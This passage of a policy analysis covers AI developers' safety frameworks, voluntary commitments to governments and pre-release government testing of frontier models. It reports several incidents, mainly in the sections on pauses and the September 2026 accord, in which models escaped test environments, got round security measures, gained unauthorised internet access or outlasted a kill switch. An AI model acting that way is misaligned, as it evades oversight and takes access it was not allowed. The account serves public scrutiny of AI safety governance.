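The case for these clauses is that once one dangerous model is available to everyone, a second company protects few people by holding back. That is often true when anyone can download the first model, because criminals will use that one. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is expensive or its developer watches for misuse, since a second model then gives criminals another option. It hardly applies to loss of control, where each additional model is a separate danger. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than the rival at least prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but the least careful developer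 with a capable model would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

### From a promise to pause to a statement of intent

In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its safety policy, which weakened its promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* describes that promise as one of the policy's cornerstones. The company still said it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

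A critic of the change wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". The critic thought Anthropic's earlier, softly binding promises had been good for safety, partly because the company treated breaking them as a serious matter, but preferred ending the experiment honestly to pretending that it worked. Kaplan's argument is what the race model would predict from a company that fears losing to less careful rivals. If he is right, a promise to stop unilaterally would probably have failed when it was most needed, and regulators should not have relied on it.

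Frameworks can still be useful without a binding promise. When several developers already use a safeguard, legislators can require it without much argument over whether it is practical. Staff can also point to a written policy when they think managers are ignoring it. On its policy page, Anthropic publishes each new version with the changes marked, along with a procedure for reporting breaches and a ban on retaliation against those who report them. But a company can easily rewrite its own rules, and the page lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

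The policy faced a more serious test in November. One of its thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. On 9 November Anthropic published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met this threshold but called the judgment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had crossed the threshold, judging by its general pace and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

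Anthropic deserves credit for making the determination on a forecast, before any single model had clearly met the threshold. Waiting for proof would have delayed awkward questions. But the company made the statement in an amendment to its share prospectus, where leaving out something investors would want to know can lead to lawsuits, so securities law may be part of the reason. Under the February version of the policy, meeting the threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to stop anything.

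Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, but his own company had not yet slowed down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This does not prove that Amodei was insincere, because he had asked for the whole industry to slow down together.

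### Decisions that cost something

Anthropic's most expensive refusal was over how its models could be used, not how fast they were developed. The company would not let the US military use them for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, according to Nolan's account of the S-1, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence department later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could also drive away other customers. This is good evidence that its leaders will lose business over a principle, but it does not show that they would hold back a model that all their customers wanted.

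In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding software faults that attackers could exploit. The organisations could then repair their systems before criminals had a similar tool. Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). That is a long time in this industry, and the delay was meant to protect outsiders, which customers give a developer little reason to do. But Anthropic was also short of computing power that year and would have struggled to serve a large model to everyone. The selected organisations included some of the biggest technology companies, and news of a model too dangerous to sell was excellent publicity. The delay is consistent with real concern, but Anthropic probably lost fewer sales than four months without the model would suggest.

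Other slowdowns followed incidents in which models acted without permission. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped using some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features.

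For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. A model inside the company had got round security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

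Stopping a company's most valuable work for eleven days is expensive, and both companies have acknowledged that such delays help competitors. But a company that cared only about money might also stop after a model escaped its controls, because another escape could destroy the company's systems or bring in regulators. These pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop training when something has visibly gone wrong, but not whether they would stop on a warning alone.

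OpenAI also delayed its share offering. In June, Axios had expected it to publish its S-1 before Anthropic set a share price. Staying private spares OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, which may help it to be careful. But OpenAI spends more than two dollars for each dollar it earns, so it has other reasons to put off publishing its accounts, and the delay is weak evidence of restraint.

### Six weeks, fourteen days and a rising share price

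On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei said that the company would use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

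*AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect and block attempted misuse. This may cost more in the short run than the training delay, because a finished model could already be earning money. Amodei called the measures experiments and did not promise to make them permanent. He also pointed out that six weeks matters when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

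Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85, which added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. If investors welcomed the delay, then caution cost less than the argument about commercial pressure implies, at least for a company with plenty of cash. Shareholders would also have lost nothing that day, so the delay could not count as a sacrifice by them. But investors may instead have been responding to rumours, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend, of a breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm the rumours, and some experts doubted them. One morning's trading is not enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of the rumours.

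Anthropic also announced a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with less and less human help. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei had already argued that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic may lengthen it.

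The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 90 days would add almost a year and a half. Even 84 days is an upper limit, because researchers can plan experiments or use the previous model while they wait. The measure would therefore slow progress very little. It has some value as a trial, since Anthropic will find out what it loses by waiting and whether its staff can keep to a wait, and legislators will want to know both.

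Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did. The November measures show that it was willing to do somewhat more alone, but they are small enough that his main point still holds.

### Evidence of haste

The best-known report of hurried testing is *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), by Criddle of the Financial Times. It said that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, when they had once had months. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, so a shorter period doesn't prove that the testing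 was worse. But they check for problems that someone has already thought of, and the tester described dangers that took time to discover. The report fits the prediction that competition cuts into safety work, although it cannot show that a manager knowingly accepted more risk to release sooner.

The New York Times reported in September 2026 on internal warnings at OpenAI. Such warnings show that people with inside knowledge were worried. They are harder to use for comparing companies, because a company that encourages dissent will have more of them than one where staff keep quiet.

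The criticism of Anthropic is different, because much of it comes from people who once saw the company as an ally. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco offices, where a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke.

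The signatures are evidence of opinion, and the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, disagreed about AI. The two facts behind the statement are harder to dismiss, because Anthropic did drop the promise and the S-1 does present AI that improves AI as central to the business. But neither fact shows that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and the same charge of racing applies to OpenAI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

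Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his essay of 30 November. He admitted to many mistakes but wrote that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The decision to stop would thus rest with people whose fortunes and reputations depend on continuing, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

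Amodei's strategy also makes Anthropic's motives hard to infer from how fast it moves. He believes that a leading developer has more power to draw others towards safer practices, so the company would try to stay ahead whether he was sincere or merely ambitious. Its influence on rivals is easier to check. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, before the White House accord of September 2026 recommended similar steps to the whole industry. If Amodei is right that rivals follow a leader's example, other developers should soon adopt waiting periods of their own.

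## Voluntary agreements between companies and governments

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that do not. In a voluntary agreement, several companies make the same safety promise to a government, usually in public and on the same day, so none has to go first. A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes. Its promise to a government is not legally binding, but if the company drops it, its rivals and the press will see that it broke its word.

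### What can give a promise force

Journalists and legislators can compare what a company promised with what it did, and a company that depends on trust will not want to be seen breaking its word. This works only if the promise is specific and outsiders can see whether the company kept it. A promise to publish a report meets both conditions, unlike a promise to maintain "robust" internal controls, which hardly anyone can check.

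A government can also reserve its contracts for companies that keep their promises, and US agencies are valuable customers. But in the best-known use of that power in 2026, President Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Other developers may doubt that caution will win them federal contracts.

The threat of strict legislation gives companies a reason to make milder voluntary commitments first. That reason lasts only while the threat is credible, and companies can weaken the threat by telling legislators that the agreement makes a law unnecessary.

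Finally, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the settlement. The fine came only after that violation because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking a resulting order. For the FTC to enforce an AI safety promise, the promise would also have to be definite enough to be false and important enough to affect what customers buy. A promise about biological weapons might not affect what they buy, because most of the people it protects aren't customers.

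### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The promises applied only to future models more capable than any then available, so the companies did not have to change products they were already selling (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #16*).

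The companies had reason to expect that law would follow, because the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said the administration was also preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. The order came three months later and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* reports that four of the signers also set up a lasting industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to support safety research and agree on good practice.

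At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. The signers included Zhipu AI of China, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that leading companies had also agreed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". But each company chose how much risk was acceptable, so it could keep this promise by setting a high limit.

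The Seoul agreement called on companies to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, so anyone could check whether they had done so. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the model evaluator METR counted twelve published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The other nine companies published theirs after promising to, several of them within weeks of the deadline. Eight signatories had not published one by the time of METR's count.

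### How well companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) breaks each of the eight 2023 commitments into criteria and scores all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero because they had disclosed nothing on the subject, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

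A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only public information and companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences private. But a company can say that an outside firm has inspected its security without revealing those details. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public promises also publish evidence of how they keep them, in a form that others can verify.

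High scores also need careful interpretation, because the study measured disclosure against promises written in 2023, when agents could do much less. OpenAI's top score in 2025 is therefore consistent with its agents breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026. The study did not compare companies' conduct before and after they signed, so it cannot show how much of the good behaviour was due to the agreement.

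Later scorecards have mostly covered companies' overall safety rather than whether they kept their promises to governments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025.

One dispute shows how little happens when a company is accused of breaking a voluntary agreement. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports that in August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them. No official had the job of deciding who was right, so the matter ended with some bad publicity.

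### The White House accord of September 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: the chip maker Nvidia and the developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, were not among the six companies.

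The text fills one page and also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of the first four promises, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the fifth:

1. Each company will run internal controls that track the abilities and alignment of its models in training and in use, in areas such as cyberattack and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also stop models from hacking.
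2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all these groups and see that the company fixes what they find.
5. The companies will meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

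The first four promises resemble the way a listed company checks its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. That system works partly because the law requires it, accounting rules define correct accounts, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion, but the accord provides no equivalent of any of these.

An auditor under the accord has to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with a weapon, and in tests it does. The auditor could truthfully report that the control works, although 40% of the requests still get through. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects more generally in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026)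 that the companies may decide how far their own oversight extends.

Even so, such an audit could find serious faults. A headline in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) links to the site's report that OpenAI's kill switch failed when a model escaped containment. An outsider could test that kind of control in advance, without any agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

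The fifth promise leaves the standards to the companies. At a G7 meeting earlier in the year, they had made a similar offer to create a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards could be enforced. The accord's signers accepted neither condition. Rivals can usually agree lawfully on how to test a model, but competition law may bar them from agreeing on when to sell it.

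### What the signers did not promise

The accord does not mention AI that speeds up AI research, one of the four dangers that recur in laws and company policies. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could comply fully and still release a dangerous model, provided that its controls were working as designed.

The accord had no deadlines in September. It still states no penalties or other consequences for companies that ignore it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. TechSpot adds that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings.

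Keeping the findings private is a problem for rivals as well as for the public. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms may keep to a joint slowdown only if they would soon learn of cheating. Under the accord, a bad audit goes only to the board of the company that failed it. Rivals therefore have little more reason to trust that company than they had before, and the accord loses one of the main advantages of a joint promise.

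Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their promises into law over time, but Trump's promise made the threat of legislation less believable. By contrast, when the companies signed in 2023, the White House was drafting an executive order.

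The administration presents this as a deliberate choice. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a declaration of mission accomplished. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He also said that with the president "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

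There is a good case for wording the accord loosely enough that it does not prescribe particular tests. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety methods. Methods for testing AI change quickly, and a statute could require companies to keep running a test that no longer detects anything. That is no reason to keep the results private, though, because a company can publish what it found whatever method it used.

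Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger, because the public bears the costs of developers' unsafe decisions. The accord does not address this externality.

### The first deadlines

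On 3 December, officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. The officials belong to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has to do:

| Promise | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
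| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee on compliance | End of January 2027 |

These dates are a real improvement because a company can now miss a deadline. But they remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts at the end of December is unlikely to complete a thorough review by the end of January, so the first board committees may have to judge compliance mostly from what the company's own staff tell them. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the committee meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

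The plan for technical controls will be the easiest for outsiders to check, since the companies have promised to announce it. The dates also make a deception case slightly easier to imagine. Whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, but a company that claimed to have hired an auditor when it had not would be making a false statement. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, became chairman of the FTC in 2025, so he knows how such cases work.

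None of these steps lets the government examine a model itself. For that, it relies on a separate voluntary framework from August, described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

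| Agreement | Companies | What companies promised to reveal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Models' abilities and limits | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | A safety framework | February 2025 |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | At first nothing, then a plan for controls | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | Alerts about serious incidents | None |

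The alerts go beyond anything in the American accord. If one developer's agents find a way out of a test environment, a prompt warning lets other developers close the same gap before their own models find it. Companies may be willing to share this information because it helps them protect their own systems. The promise on testing is weaker than the American one because "where appropriate" lets a signer decide that a test is unnecessary.

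The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Google and Meta had agreed at the White House six weeks earlier to accept outside auditors, so they evidently did not oppose every such promise, but two of the largest developers now have no duty under the Call to warn the others. The Call also lacks the two governments with the most power over leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, so they are the easiest companies to hold to a common standard.

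### When a promise changes conduct

The chemical industry has a longer record with voluntary commitments. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. At first it had no penalties or outside inspections. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members were cutting their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined. They suspected that some companies had joined to improve their reputation without following the code. Frontier AI companies are easier to monitor because there are far fewer of them, but they face the same temptation to make commitments for the sake of reputation and not follow them.

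Voluntary AI agreements have a shorter and more mixed record. Nine companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, which gave them a deadline and a specific document to produce. The 2023 promise to protect model weights had neither, and most companies disclosed nothing on the subject. This suggests that governments get more from modest promises they can check than from ambitious ones they can't, though it isn't proof, because writing a policy is also much cheaper than securing a data centre against spies.

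Companies are also more likely to sign agreements to do what they already do. Rugaber and colleagues report that the signers of the September accord were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators, so neither decision can be credited to the accord. If the accord changes anything, it will probably be at companies that had done less, where safety staff can now point to their chief executive's signature when they ask for an auditor. By February 2027 outsiders should be able to see which companies have published a plan, but they may never learn what the auditors found.

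## Government testing before a model is released

Under a voluntary agreement, officials learn about a model mainly from the company that built it. Pre-release testing gives them their own evidence. Specialists examine a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before outsiders can use it, while the developer can still add safeguards or warn the people most at risk.

### How a test works

Customers use frontier models through filters that block dangerous requests. Government testers often have some of those filters switched off to learn what a model could do for someone who got past them or stole the weights. They test the filters separately by trying to defeat them. Britain's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But for some kinds of harmful request,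 experts had to work 40 times as hard to get past one model's safeguards as another's, though the two models were released only six months apart.

Testers also try to draw out the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation, because a model that fails at first may succeed with more attempts, more computing time or better tools. AISI can give a model a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, search the web and break a long task into steps. The institute's tests range from automatically marked question sets to simulated company networks that the model must break into. It also runs human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

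The results then have to be compared with a threshold, which can take a good deal of judgment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks in which a model must turn known software faults into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built a private set from 20 more recently disclosed faults. While working on these, Astra found and used two faults that the software's maintainers did not know about. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework.

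A bad test result does not by itself stop a release, because a government needs a separate legal power to force a developer to wait. The developer may strengthen its filters, offer the model only to selected customers or delay the release, and officials may warn the people whose systems are at risk.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

American testing grew out of voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI, NIST's testing centre. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The new agreements came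 a month after Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations.

The White House postponed a draft order on the subject in May. An idea then circulating in Washington was an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before sale as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June explicitly rejects this. Its full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following arrangement in section 3:

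1. **Benchmark.** Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
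3. **Access.** The agencies design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get the model early, in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.
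5. **No licence.** Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for any public release that follows. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could receive it on 1 September, three months before the public. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the text. News reports commonly described this as a 30-day review before public release, and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) both put it roughly that way.

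The order could reduce harm mainly by giving partners early access, which lets them repair their systems before a model's wider release, as the organisations that received Mythos early could. Section 2 also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies check newly found software faults and coordinate repairs. These repairs could reduce harm even if the government never held back a model. They would do much less against biological weapons or a model that evades its supervisors, and the order's benchmark covers neither.

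The arrangement is less voluntary than it looks, because a company that refuses to hand over a model still cannot avoid the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The designation could affect customers and insurers even if it carries no legal duty.

Section 3(c) gave up less than it seems to because, as Just Security points out, a compulsory licence would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still builds a government benchmark that can detect when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, also said in the group's response that the order showed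 the beginnings of a more systematic approach. A benchmark would be useful to a later Congress whatever it decided, because legislators could see how often the test gave a clear answer.

### From the order to a secret framework

The government began to influence releases before it had a framework. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after fixing a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards (AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*).

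OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports. The full launch came on 9 July, so the review delayed general sales by 13 days. Sam Altman told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

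Critics on the left and right concluded that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The sequence of events only partly supports them. Axios' source said that OpenAI was working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the only reason OpenAI cooperated.

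The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but it would not describe the contents or name the companies that had seen them (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day it went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. People briefed at those meetings gave the main points to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

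- The framework covers closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It clearly defines neither condition.
- During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
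- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right, because the White House can offer a Chinese developer little in return for cooperating. But the exclusion also covers American open models, which the government could test before release if their developers agreed. The case for early testing is stronger for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

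Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Testing has continued anyway. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the US government was among Astra's first testers and helped write the rules for access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testing or the rule-writing followed the framework.

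### What government tests have found

AISI and CAISI publish many of their test results, and the results on cyberattacks are the most detailed. AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens.

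| Model | Results published | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not reported | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, and it succeeded 73% of the time. The May result comes from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

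The jump from three takeovers to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The wider trend is more convincing because it rests on many tasks. AISI tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. In a post quoted by Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI said it could not yet tell whether this was a single jump or a lasting change.

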